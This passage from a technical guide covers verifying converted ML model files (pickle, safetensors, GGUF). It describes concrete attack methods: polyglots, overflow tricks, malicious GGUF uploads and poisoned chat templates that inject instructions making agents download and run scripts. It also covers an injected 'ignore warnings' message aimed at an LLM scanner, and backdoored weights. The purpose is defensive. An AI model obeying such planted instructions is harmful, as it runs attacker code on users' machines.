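Qin and colleagues tested the four scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. Their benchmark includes models from the PickleBall study, but they left out one file that study had counted as malicious. They inspected it, ran it in a sandbox, and found it harmless.

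| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

F1 combines the share of malicious files that a scanner finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect scanner scores 1. The error rates cover only the files that each scanner could scan, which makes ModelScan look better than it is. It missed 7 of the 83 malicious files it scanned, and it couldn't scan the other 9.

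DITTO's results are the best by a wide margin, but they come from the researchers who built both the tool and the benchmark. The malicious files either predate DITTO or demonstrate weaknesses in other scanners, so the test doesn't show how well DITTO would resist an attacker who had studied it. Even if the 92 files were a random sample of attacks, DITTO finding all of them would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

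DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious files, mostly or entirely harmless demonstrations that did things like print a message. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. The default model produced 20 false alarms over three runs, and in seven of those alarms its label contradicted its explanation.

An attacker can also put instructions to the language model in the pickle's text. Qin and colleagues hid a malicious call among more than 800 steps, along with a message telling the model to ignore warnings. DITTO still identified the attack, but the test was preliminary, and the researchers acknowledge that more sophisticated attempts might succeed.

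### Why most alarms are false

False alarms matter more when malicious files are rare. In an earlier test, Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 benign files, or 25.1%. At that rate, if one file in 10,000 were malicious, PickleScan would flag it along with about 2,510 harmless files, and a flagged file would have only a 0.04% chance of being malicious. At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer could need more than 400 hours to find the malicious file.

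The one-in-10,000 rate is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend heavily on it. Even if one file in 100 were malicious, fewer than 4% of the flagged files would be. At one in 10,000, DITTO would flag about 70 harmless files for each malicious one, few enough for a person to review.

PickleScan's false-alarm rate also depends on which files are tested. The 706 files include the 21 that Hugging Face had already labelled unsafe, which raises the rate slightly. Without them it is 22.8%, and on the larger benchmark it is 28.7%. At any of these rates, people who see hundreds of false alarms are likely to start dismissing alarms, and may then dismiss a real one.

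### Whether to scan first

HiddenLayer's advice to scan first is worth following because scans are quick and detect crude attacks. The older scanners take about a fifth of a second per file, and PickleScan flagged every malicious file it managed to scan in the benchmark.

A scan is also useful when the operator plans to convert the model. A parsing converter would discard a hidden call to `eval`, but whoever put it there might also have tampered with the weights, so the operator would want to know about it before releasing the converted model.

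A clean scan means only that the scanner recognised nothing dangerous in the streams it found. It may have missed some streams, and its lists may be incomplete, so a clean result doesn't show that the original file is safe to load. Hugging Face warns that its scan is "not 100% foolproof", maintains its lists on a best-effort basis, and leaves users responsible for checking whether a file is safe. Any attack the scanner missed will run if someone loads the file with Python's ordinary unpickler.

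## Checking the converted file: the 2023 safetensors audit

However the converter reads the source, the verifier has to check the new file, because an attacker may have written it. The safetensors format makes this fairly easy, since a short header accounts for every byte after it.

### The layout, byte by byte

The current specification, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, divides a file into three parts:

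1. Eight bytes hold a whole number, N, which is the length of the header. The number is little-endian, meaning that its least significant byte comes first.
2. The next N bytes hold the header, written in JSON, a common text notation for names and values. It gives each tensor's name, dtype, shape and two offsets. Spaces may follow the closing bracket.
3. The rest of the file holds the tensors' raw bytes.

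The offsets count from the start of the third part. They mark the tensor's first byte and the position just after its last byte, so the tensor's length is the difference between them.

Take a file with two tensors of 32-bit floating-point numbers (F32), which use four bytes each. `embed.weight` has shape [2, 3], so its six numbers take up 24 bytes. `norm.weight` has shape [2] and takes up 8. This is the header, with a line break added for display:

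```
{"embed.weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},
"norm.weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[24,32]}}
```

It has 133 characters. Hugging Face's library pads headers with spaces to a multiple of eight, so N is 136, or 88 in hexadecimal:

| Bytes in the file | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | `88 00 00 00 00 00 00 00`, the header length |
| 8–140 | The JSON text |
| 141–143 | Three spaces |
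| 144–167 | The six numbers of `embed.weight` |
| 168–175 | The two numbers of `norm.weight` |

The file must be exactly 8 + 136 + 32 = 176 bytes long. A program can confirm this without reading the weights. It sorts the tensors by offset and checks that the first starts at 0, that each later one starts where the previous one ended, and that each length matches the shape and dtype. The last tensor's end offset plus N plus 8 must equal the file size.

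### The ten findings

Early versions of the library made only some of these checks. Two consultants from Trail of Bits reviewed it from 20 to 24 March 2023, and the company examined Hugging Face's fixes on 26 April. Dahlgren and colleagues rated none of the ten findings as high severity:

| | Problem | Severity | Outcome in April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No comparison of the offsets with the amount of tensor data | Medium | The library rejects missing or extra bytes |
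| 2 | Size calculations could overflow | Medium | The library reports an error |
| 3 | Tensors could have no elements | Informational | Hugging Face made a fix, then reverted it |
| 4 | A program could request rows outside a tensor | Low | The library checks the request |
| 5 | Too few tests with hostile files | Medium | Hugging Face added tests |
| 6 | Bad metadata could crash the writer | Informational | The writer returns an error |
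| 7 | JSON parsers could read one header differently | Low | Hugging Face improved the documentation |
| 8 | The conversion script could run code from a pickle | Undetermined | Hugging Face added a warning and a prompt |
| 9 | Python dependencies had no fixed versions | Low | Hugging Face fixed the versions |
| 10 | No check for NaN or infinite values | Informational | Hugging Face documented this |

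The auditors counted nine findings as resolved, but for three of them (7, 8 and 10) Hugging Face had only changed the documentation or added a warning, so a service that relies on the library still has to handle those problems itself.

*Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the sponsors' summary published by EleutherAI, reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That is a fair summary for the code that reads safetensors files, but it leaves out the conversion script.

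### Trailing bytes and polyglots

The audited library checked that the tensors followed one another, but not that the last one ended at the end of the file. The example file would still have been valid with a gigabyte of other data after byte 175. If a file was too short, the library accepted it, then crashed when a program tried to read a missing tensor.

An attacker could use trailing bytes to make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. ZIP readers look for an archive's index at the end of the file and tolerate other data at the start. A `.keras` model is a ZIP archive, so an attacker could append one to a safetensors file. A reviewer might then test the harmless safetensors model while another program loaded a backdoored Keras model from the same file. Both would have the same digest, since it covers the whole file.

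Dahlgren and colleagues made polyglots of safetensors with Keras, ZIP, PDF and TFRecords, a TensorFlow data format. They distributed the examples inside their report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive.

The library now requires the tensors to cover the whole data section. This stops only the simplest kind of polyglot, although the specification describes it as preventing polyglots in general. An attacker can still place a ZIP archive inside the last declared tensor. Every byte then belongs to a tensor, and the archive's index is still at the end of the file, where ZIP readers look for it. A list of expected tensor names will expose the archive if the attacker adds a new tensor to hold it, but not if the archive replaces a few rows of a real tensor.

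A verifier can also test whether the output is a readable ZIP archive, for example with Python's `zipfile.is_zipfile`, and quarantine the file if it is. The remaining risk is small because a program that opens the file as safetensors still gets only numbers.

Another kind of polyglot uses the start of the file. Many programs recognise a format by its signature, a fixed sequence of opening bytes. A safetensors file opens with its header length, which an attacker can choose up to the library's limit of 100 million bytes. That limit rules out the PDF signature `%PDF-1.7`, which is about four quintillion when read as a header length. But the four-byte ZIP signature followed by four zero bytes is 67,324,752, which is allowed. An attacker could pad a header to that length with spaces, and a program that checked only the first four bytes would identify the file as a ZIP archive.

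A lower limit prevents this and should reject few legitimate files, since real headers are small. The header of SmolLM-135M, a small language model, is 30,368 bytes long. The auditors also recommended adding a signature and a version number to the format, but it still has neither.

The source file can be ambiguous too. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) announced a fickling module that identifies polyglots among PyTorch's file formats. Running it before conversion could reveal a source file that two versions of PyTorch would load differently.

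### Sizes that wrap around to zero

The library calculates a tensor's expected length by multiplying its dimensions together and then by the size of one element. A maliciously chosen shape can make this product overflow and wrap around, as it can in a parsing converter. For example, a tensor of shape [2^32, 2^32] has 2^64 elements, one more than the largest unsigned 64-bit integer, so the count wraps to 0.

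In the audited version, an attacker could give this tensor, which claimed to hold 18 quintillion values, the offsets [0, 0]. The library calculated a length of zero bytes, found that it matched the offsets, and accepted the tensor even though it had no data. A program that later read part of the tensor would crash, because Rust, the library's language, stops a program that reads outside an array. A reader written in C might instead return whatever was in the neighbouring memory.

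The library now uses multiplication that reports an overflow. Tests in *tensor.rs* (version 0.7.0, on docs.rs) cover both places where one can occur. The shape [2, 18446744073709551614] overflows when the dimensions are multiplied. The shape [2, 9223372036854775807] has just under 2^64 elements, so it overflows only when that count is multiplied by the element size.

The same mistake remains in `TensorView::new`, a function that describes a tensor in memory. In May 2026, *safetensors-poc* (Gachara, 2026) showed that the function still accepts shape [2^32, 2^32] with no data, which can cause a crash. Gachara rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10, but it is less dangerous to a conversion service than that suggests. When the library loads a file, it validates the header first and doesn't call this function, so a malicious safetensors file can't trigger the crash by itself. Programs that pass untrusted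 shapes directly to the function are exposed.

### Two parsers, two models

JSON's standards don't settle what a parser should do when a name appears twice. Python's parser keeps the last entry, while buger/jsonparser, a popular parser for the Go language, keeps the first. Suppose that a header describes two tensors of 24 bytes each, in this order:

```
a: [0, 24]    b: [24, 48]    a: [24, 48]    b: [0, 24]
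```

| Parser's rule | Bytes used for `a` | Bytes used for `b` |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first entry | 0–23 | 24–47 |
| Keep the last entry | 24–47 | 0–23 |

Both readings cover all 48 bytes, so the length check passes, but the two tensors swap positions. If the verifier follows one rule and a user's program follows the other, the verifier approves a different model from the one the user runs. With more entries, an attacker could store both clean and backdoored weights in one file, as long as each reading still covered every byte.

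The specification now forbids duplicate names and warns that some parsers may not enforce the rule. Version 0.7.0 of Hugging Face's library has no explicit check or test for repeated tensor names, although Dahlgren and colleagues wrote that the library rejects them. It collects the tensors in a hash map, where a second entry ordinarily replaces the first. An operator should therefore reject duplicates in the verifier's own code.

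The library also doesn't enforce its specification's rule that a header must start with `{`. In version 0.7.0, the check is commented out beside a note to add it in version 0.4.0, which CERN's package index dates to October 2023. A file whose header starts with a space will therefore load in the main library but fail in a stricter reader. The auditors advised eventually replacing JSON with a binary encoding that would prevent such differences, but Hugging Face kept JSON.

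### Empty tensors, NaN and infinity

Hugging Face tried to ban tensors with no elements, such as one of shape [2, 0]. It reverted the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain them, and the ban would have made legitimate files unreadable. An empty tensor takes up no space in the data section, but its header entry can still declare an enormous dimension. For example, the shape [1000000000000, 0] is valid but could cause problems in a program that reserves memory for each row. A verifier can guard against this by accepting an empty tensor only when its shape exactly matches the expected one.

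The format also permits NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0 divided by 0) and positive or negative infinity. Their presence doesn't prove tampering, because some models use negative infinity to mask positions they should ignore, and a failed training run can fill the weights with NaN.

A change in the number of infinite or NaN values during conversion is more informative than their presence alone. The largest finite 16-bit floating-point (F16) value is 65,504, so a larger F32 weight may become infinite when a converter reduces it to F16. The verifier can count the infinite and NaN values in each converted tensor and compare the counts with those from the source. To check that two tensors are identical, it should compare their bytes, because NaN does not equal itself in ordinary floating-point comparisons.

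### Changes since the audit

The audit produced a much fuller specification. The previous version, in docs.rs' *Safetensors*, described the file's three parts in a few lines and had no rules about duplicates, gaps or empty tensors. The docs.rs copy from just after the audit contains nearly all the current rules.

The main change since the audit is a longer list of dtypes, some of them smaller than a byte. A 4-bit type packs two values into each byte, so the library now calculates sizes in bits. It rejects a tensor of three 4-bit values, because 12 bits don't fill a whole number of bytes. The project moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) left the format unchanged but promised formal support for more compressed types. A June 2026 release then added new dtypes, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future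 of Open Source AI*. A verifier should reject any dtype that isn't on its list, so an operator has to update that list deliberately when the format adds new ones.

In June 2026, Snyk, a company that tracks flaws in software packages, listed no known vulnerabilities in the safetensors package itself. Such a list covers only reported flaws, and Gachara's report shows that unlisted ones can exist. It is unclear whether anyone has audited the library again.

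### A strict header reader

The checks fit in a short program that uses only Python's standard library:

```python
import json, math, os

BITS = {"BOOL": 8, "U8": 8, "I8": 8, "I16": 16, "F16": 16, "BF16": 16,
        "I32": 32, "F32": 32, "I64": 64, "F64": 64}
MAX_HEADER = 10_000_000

def need(ok, problem):
    if not ok:
        raise ValueError(problem)

def unique(pairs):
    need(len(dict(pairs)) == len(pairs), "repeated name")
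    return dict(pairs)

def read_header(path):
    size = os.path.getsize(path)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        n = int.from_bytes(f.read(8), "little")
        need(n <= MAX_HEADER and 8 + n <= size, "bad header length")
        text = f.read(n).decode("utf-8")
    need(text.startswith("{"), "bad first character")
    tensors = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=unique)
    notes = tensors.pop("__metadata__", {})
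    need(all(type(v) is str for v in notes.values()), "bad metadata")

    position = 0
    for name, t in sorted(tensors.items(),
                          key=lambda item: item[1]["data_offsets"]):
        begin, end = t["data_offsets"]
        shape = t["shape"]
        need(len(shape) <= 8, "too many dimensions")
        need(all(type(v) is int and v >= 0 for v in [begin, end, *shape]),
             "bad number")
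        need(begin == position, "gap or overlap")
        need((end - begin) * 8 == math.prod(shape) * BITS[t["dtype"]],
             "wrong length")
        position = end
    need(8 + n + position == size, "missing or trailing bytes")
    return tensors
```

Python integers don't overflow, so the multiplication is safe. The overlap check stops a small file from filling a large amount of memory by listing the same bytes under thousands of names. The verifier rejects the file if any exception occurs, including one from an unknown dtype.

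The verifier can then also open the file with Hugging Face's library and approve it only if both readers list the same tensors. This catches some parser differentials before users encounter them.

### From a valid file to the expected model

A file can pass all these checks and still be useless. It might lack a layer, or contain only one tensor of zeros. To catch such errors, the verifier needs a schema that lists the expected name, shape and dtype of each tensor in the model.

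The schema has to come from somewhere other than the converter. A trusted model library already contains the definitions of common architectures, and needs only a few numbers, such as the number of layers, to work out every shape. PyTorch can build a model on its `meta` device, where tensors have shapes and dtypes but no memory for their values. An ordinary computer can therefore produce the schema of a model too large for it to load. For GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, the code looks like this:

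```python
import torch
from transformers import GPT2Config, GPT2LMHeadModel

LIMITS = {"n_layer": 200, "n_head": 256, "n_embd": 32_768,
          "n_positions": 1_000_000, "vocab_size": 1_000_000}

def schema(raw):                 # raw: config.json, parsed as plain JSON
    values = {}
    for key, limit in LIMITS.items():
        value = raw[key]
        if type(value) is not int or not 1 <= value <= limit:
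            raise ValueError("bad " + key)
        values[key] = value
    with torch.device("meta"):
        model = GPT2LMHeadModel(GPT2Config(**values))
    return {name: tuple(t.shape) for name, t in model.state_dict().items()}
```

The numbers come from the model's `config.json`, which the attacker may have written. The code allocates no weights, but every layer still creates Python objects, so without the limits, a billion layers would exhaust the memory.

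The code copies five numbers from the configuration file and ignores the rest. Giving the library the whole configuration would be riskier. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers that let configuration data override the setting that forbids running a model's own code. For the same reason, the operator's program should choose the model class from a short list and never import one from the repository. If an unusual model depends on a setting that the code ignores, the shapes won't match and the verifier will stop, which is a safe way to fail.

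This job needs two large libraries, PyTorch and Transformers, so it runs in its own container and gives the verifier a plain list. The list above omits dtypes because a new model normally starts in F32, whatever precision its author later saved it in. The expected dtypes come from the second reading job's list of the source's tensors, adjusted for any precision change the operator requested.

### Which differences are errors

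Honest models often differ from the schema in a few known ways:

| Difference | When to accept it | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A name is missing | The model ties it to another tensor that is present | Error |
| There is an extra name | It is on a reviewed list for that architecture | Error |
| Every name lacks the same prefix | One fixed rule restores all the names | Error |
| The dtype has changed | The operator requested that exact change | Error |
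| The shape is different | A reviewed rule for that architecture explains it | Error |
| Packed weights and scales replace ordinary weights | The operator has a separate schema for that quantized format | Quarantine |

Tied weights account for many missing names. GPT-2 uses the same table to read in words and to choose output words, so `lm_head.weight` and `transformer.wte.weight` are one tensor with two names. Hugging Face's saving code, in a copy hosted at GeneNetwork, discards the duplicates it identifies. To confirm that nothing was lost, the verifier can compare the second reader's digests for the two names in the source file. If they differ, dropping one changes the stored data, and a person should review the file.

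Extra names can be harmless too. The safetensors test suite includes a list of 160 tensors modelled on GPT-2. Twelve of them, with names like `h.0.attn.bias`, have shape [1, 1, 1024, 1024]. Despite the name, each is a fixed mask that prevents the model from using later words. Newer versions of Transformers create these masks as needed, so the schema doesn't include them.

The verifier should be stricter about shapes. GPT-2 stores one of its matrices as [768, 2304], while most PyTorch models would store the same kind of matrix as [2304, 768]. Both versions have the same number of bytes, so the verifier can detect a transposition only from the schema. Transposing a square matrix, such as [768, 768], doesn't change its shape, so the verifier has to compare the values with the source.

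Changing the precision during conversion complicates that comparison, because the second reading job must apply the same rounding before computing its digests. It is simpler to convert at the original precision, verify the result exactly, and then reduce the precision in a separate job that starts from the verified file.

Large models are often split into several files called shards, with an index that records which file holds each tensor. The verifier checks each shard's header, then confirms that every expected tensor name appears exactly once across all shards. It can then write a new index from those headers and discard the original, which avoids relying on the original's file names. Relying on such names caused the flaw described in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-64045 · Hugging Face · Diffusers* (2026), where an index could point outside the model's folder.

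### Why the verifier stays away from the pickle

If these checks ran inside the converter, a model could replace them, as HiddenLayer's model replaced the size check. The verifier therefore runs in its own container and reads only the copied output and the two lists.

If the verifier opened the source with a restricted loader to compare the tensors directly, an attacker who found another flaw like the memory corruption in PyTorch's weights-only mode could take over the verifier and approve any output. A malicious pickle that takes over the second reading job lets the attacker falsify only that job's list. If the converter has not been compromised, the false list won't match its output, and the verifier will reject the file.

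## The malicious GGUF files of November 2026

The safetensors library rejects files that contain undeclared bytes, which limits what an attacker can do. Many people who run language models on their own computers instead use GGUF, a tensor format that keeps the weights, the metadata and usually a chat template in one file. Like safetensors, GGUF has no instruction for running code, but in November 2026 attackers used GGUF files to carry a Windows trojan, a program that gives its operator control of the victim's computer. The attackers also used GGUF files to plant instructions for AI agents, programs that let a language model take actions such as running commands.

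### What the scan found

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Düzgün, a security researcher who publishes through a project called Malspark, found five malicious GGUF repositories from two accounts. Their download counters stood at 2,428 the next day. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) relays the figures for each account:

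| | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 2 | 3, with identical copies of one model |
| Downloads | 1,946 | 482 |
| Added to the file | A trojan after the last tensor, and later an altered chat template | An altered chat template |
| Effect of the template | The model opened every answer with a command | If the user's message contained "What is", the model received a false instruction to download and run a script |
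| Who had to act | A person who ran the command | An agent with permission to run commands |

Loading the files did not run anything. The Mir2k attack worked only if a user copied the command from the chat window and ran it. The command then extracted the trojan from the model file on disk. The timdedid attack needed a model that followed the false instruction and an agent that could carry it out. Nobody knows how often either attack worked. Düzgün describes the downloads as victims in the title but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people.

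The models Mir2k uploaded on 22 and 24 November had the trojan attached but used ordinary templates. Mir2k replaced the templates on 26 November, so anyone who downloaded the models before then has the trojan without the trigger. A reviewer who approved the first upload and then fetched the model again by name would have received a different file, so the fetcher should request one exact revision.

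*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, so it found about one malicious repository in 45,000. The true rate could be higher, because the scan looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes and could not have detected a backdoor trained into the weights.

### How far others have confirmed it

Düzgün also publishes gguf-radar, a free tool that detects both tricks and rebuilds clean files, and so has some interest in presenting the threat as serious. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) provides the best outside check. On 29 November, the German site queried Hugging Face's API and found all five repositories disabled. It also found that a timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, and had 173 downloads. The file's digest matched the one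 in Düzgün's analysis.

This confirms that the repositories existed and that a file with the published digest was circulating. It doesn't confirm what the trojan does, because KIberblick did not download the model, and the other news reports mostly relay Düzgün's findings.

Hugging Face does not appear to have made a public statement. Faisal reports that it disabled the repositories for breaching its content policy, and that the counters had reached 2,807 by then. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黄, 2026) adds that Hugging Face acted after receiving a report. The article also describes Mir2k's early files as completely clean, which conflicts with Düzgün's account.

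Hugging Face's virus scan probably never examined the larger files. KIberblick points out that the scan covers only files under 2 GB, and one of the Mir2k models has nine billion weights. Even at four bits per weight, those take up about 4.5 GB.

### Where a GGUF file really ends

A GGUF file has five parts, in this order:

1. The header holds a signature, a version number and the number of tensors and metadata entries.
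2. The metadata holds named values, including the model's architecture, its tokenizer settings and the chat template.
3. The tensor table gives each tensor's name, shape, type and offset.
4. Padding fills the space up to an alignment boundary, a position divisible by a fixed number.
5. The data section holds the weights.

Runtimes, the programs that load a model and generate text, read only the byte ranges that the tensor table describes. According to Düzgün, llama.cpp and LM Studio ignore anything after the last tensor. Mir2k put its trojan there, and the models still worked normally.

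Searching the bytes after the tensor data for known malware is unreliable. In one Mir2k model, about half a megabyte of filler followed the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, compression had removed every recognisable signature. Comparing the file's actual size with its expected size works in both cases. The expected size can be calculated from the tensor table by adding the starting offset of the data section to the end of the farthest tensor, measured from that start.

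The table doesn't include each tensor's length, so the verifier has to calculate it from the shape and type. Many GGUF models are quantized, meaning they store weights at reduced precision in small blocks. The type Q8_0, for example, packs 32 weights into 34 bytes. A verifier that doesn't recognise a type can't find the end of the tensor and has to reject the file.

Take the two tensors from the safetensors example, with 24 and 8 bytes, in a GGUF file whose tensor table ends at byte 1,000. The alignment is 32, the usual value:

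| Position | Calculation | Byte |
|---|---|---|
| Data section starts | 1,000, rounded up to a multiple of 32 | 1,024 |
| `embed.weight` ends | 1,024 + 24 | 1,048 |
| `norm.weight` starts | 1,048, rounded up | 1,056 |
| `norm.weight` ends | 1,056 + 8 | 1,064 |
| Final padding ends | 1,064, rounded up | 1,088 |

Some programs pad the last tensor, so an honest file may have either 1,064 or 1,088 bytes. This function finds the end without the final padding:

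```python
def round_up(n, step):
    return -(-n // step) * step

def true_end(table_end, tensors, alignment=32):
    # tensors: (offset, length) pairs in bytes, sorted by offset
    start = round_up(table_end, alignment)
    position = 0
    for offset, length in tensors:
        if offset != round_up(position, alignment):
            raise ValueError("gap or overlap")
        position = offset + length
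    return start + position
```

The verifier accepts a file only if its size equals this result or the result rounded up, and every padding byte is zero. It should also require an alignment of 32, because a GGUF file can declare its own alignment, and an attacker could declare a very large one to hide a program in the padding before the weights.

The overlap check matters because GGUF readers handle overlapping tensors differently. In one demonstration, a Python GGUF reader accepted a file in which two tensors used the same bytes, while llama.cpp's loader rejected it.

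### Rebuilding the file from its declared fields

An operator can remove the extra bytes by writing a new file instead of editing the old one. The rebuilding program reads the tables and writes a new header, the metadata entries on a reviewed list, and a new tensor table. It then copies exactly the calculated number of bytes for each tensor and fills the gaps with zeros, which leaves out any bytes that no table entry describes.

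Each tensor's digest should be the same before and after, while the digest of the whole file changes. The service should record both versions and send the original to quarantine.

Rebuilding a GGUF file removes only data that the file doesn't declare. An attacker could list the trojan as an additional tensor, and a faithful rebuild would copy it. The verifier would detect the extra tensor by checking its name against the schema of expected tensor names. The chat template is also copied, because it is a declared field, unless the operator replaces it.

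gguf-radar automates the rebuild. Düzgün says it also clears two other hiding places, which only lab tests have used so far. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advised readers to inspect its code and run it in isolation, as its public repository was only two days old.

### The chat template

A language model receives one continuous text, not a list of messages. The chat template is a small program that builds this text from the conversation. It adds markers to show which parts come from the user, the model, or the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. The runtime applies the template before every answer, and the user doesn't normally see the result.

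A template in a properly restricted runtime can't start programs on the computer. JFrog's *GGUF SSTI* reports only one publicly known case in which loading a GGUF model could run code through its template. That flaw, CVE-2024-34359, affected versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72, which gave templates access to Python. Updating the library fixes the flaw but doesn't stop the 2026 attacks, which used ordinary template features to add text.

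Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described poisoned chat templates in July 2025. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) then measured their effect on 18 models from seven families. The altered templates in that study checked the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If they found it, they put the attacker's instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise they produced exactly the same text as the original templates. The change took fewer than ten lines, and templates can be hundreds of lines long.

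| Test | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 90% | 15% |
| Answers containing the attacker's web address, in plain view | 0% | 90% |
| The same address in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| The same address in encoded form | 0% | 67% |

The results barely changed when the researchers repeated the tests with three of the models in four runtimes. The effect varied between models. With the trigger present, Llama-3.1-70B answered 0.2% of the factual questions correctly, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B answered 68% correctly. Fogel and colleagues found that models which follow instructions more faithfully were easier to exploit, though they don't claim that one causes the other.

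The researchers added the trigger phrase to the prompts, so these figures measure what happens once it appears, not how often real users would type it. The timdedid account avoided relying on a rare phrase by choosing "What is", which appears in many questions.

Triggered templates also hijacked agents on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks. Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's task in 61% of cases and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%. Qwen3-8B did so in 19%, partly because it often reached its token limit while still reasoning.

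Fogel and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that their attack bypassed every defence they tested. On a second benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%. However, the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks, so the defence was useless in practice.

The same researchers uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face. A screenshot of one shows that a security scan finished without a warning. The researchers had reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025, and the company replied a week later that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio answered that users are responsible for deciding which models to trust. The timdedid models followed the same pattern 17 months after the report to Hugging Face.

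### Choosing a template for the converted model

Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template from the downloaded file and comparing it with the one the original developer published. This takes little effort and reveals any added lines, but it also flags legitimate customisations. They also suggest scanning for templates that search the user's message for a phrase and then add a system instruction. An attacker can disguise that pattern, for example by encoding the phrase. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would have meant about 2,260 false alarms in Düzgün's scan, alongside five real cases.

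A conversion service can avoid most of this work by discarding the untrusted file's template and using a copy from the original developer that a person has read. Comparing the two templates is still worthwhile, because an unexplained difference is another reason to quarantine the file. The reviewer should read the template from the file itself, since Pillar Security warns that a repository page can display a clean template while the download contains a poisoned one.

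Converting a GGUF model to safetensors would not solve the problem by itself. Düzgün notes that safetensors and PyTorch models have the same kind of template in a companion file.

### Flaws in GGUF parsers

A malicious file can also exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an integer overflow in the llama.cpp function that opens GGUF files. Unlike the safetensors library, llama.cpp is written in C and C++. The overflow allowed reads and writes outside the program's reserved memory. It had a severity score of 8.9 out of 10, and the developers have fixed it.

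OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) covers a less serious problem in versions up to b5693, where a file could trigger an assertion, an internal check that stops the program. Its severity score is 7.5 out of 10, based entirely on exposure of confidential data, which is odd because such a flaw would normally only cause a crash.

Metadata can cause damage even when the tensor table is correct. *llamacpp gguf loader pocs*, an undated set of demonstrations on Hugging Face, includes a file that declares 1,073,741,824 layers and omits some related settings. Loading it made llama.cpp write outside its reserved memory. Another file supplied one byte for a table, but the program read four. These are a researcher's own tests of one version, not a published advisory, but they are a good reason to check metadata values against the schema before any runtime loads a file.

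*Bleeding Llama* describes a flaw that particularly concerns conversion services because it occurred while a server was changing a model's number format. The server reserved memory for a tensor based on the shape declared in a crafted GGUF file. The file contained too little data, but the reading function returned the available bytes without an error. The rest of the buffer still held old data from the server's memory, which could then be written into the new model. A converter prevents this by calculating each tensor's length and checking that the file contains that much data before reading it.

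GGUF output therefore needs the same isolation as the pickle did. The strict reader runs first, in its own container. An operator who also wants to check that llama.cpp can load the file should do so in another container. If that test fails, the service quarantines the file. A file that loads in llama.cpp must still have passed the strict reader.

### What a correct conversion preserves

A perfect converter copies the weights exactly, including anything an attacker put there, such as a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound programs until a prompt mentions a certain company, then add a security flaw. Fogel and colleagues cite several ways to create backdoors, including poisoned training data and direct changes to the weights. They also cite work by Hubinger and others on "sleeper agents", models whose hidden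 behaviour persisted through later safety training.

Unlike a poisoned template, a trained-in backdoor has no readable text for a reviewer to find. The verifier's comparison with the source will pass, because the source contains the same backdoor. Quantization isn't a dependable protection either, because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour.

The weights can also carry hidden data that has no effect on the model's answers. Düzgün traces this technique to *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that wrote malware into the low bits of weights. Flipping the lowest bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight changes its value by at most about one part in eight million. At one bit per weight, Mir2k's 11.47 MB trojan would need about 92 million weights, or 1.3% of a model with seven billion. The file would still have the right size, tensor names and shapes, with no trailing bytes.

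Data hidden this way does nothing until another program extracts it, so it doesn't endanger someone who only runs the model. Converting 32-bit floating-point numbers (F32) to 16-bit ones (F16) shortens the fraction from 23 bits to 10, which destroys any data hidden in the lowest 13. But an attacker can use higher bits, or start with a 16-bit model that the service will copy exactly.

Comparing a file with the original developer's release can detect both kinds of change, but only if the uploader claims not to have changed the weights. In that case, every tensor's digest should match. A fine-tuned model legitimately differs from the original, so the comparison can't distinguish honest training from tampering.

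Developers typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers produce the quantized GGUF versions. An operator can often avoid having to trust a volunteer by downloading the developer's weights and quantizing them locally.

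## Companion files and integrity digests: the 2026 Transformers and Diffusers flaws

An operator who starts from the original developer's weights still needs their companion files, including a configuration that describes the model's architecture and a tokenizer that turns text into numbers and back. Most of these files are plain text, but model libraries act on their contents. In 2026, researchers described flaws in Hugging Face's Transformers and Diffusers libraries that let an attacker run code through companion files, even when the weights were in safetensors.

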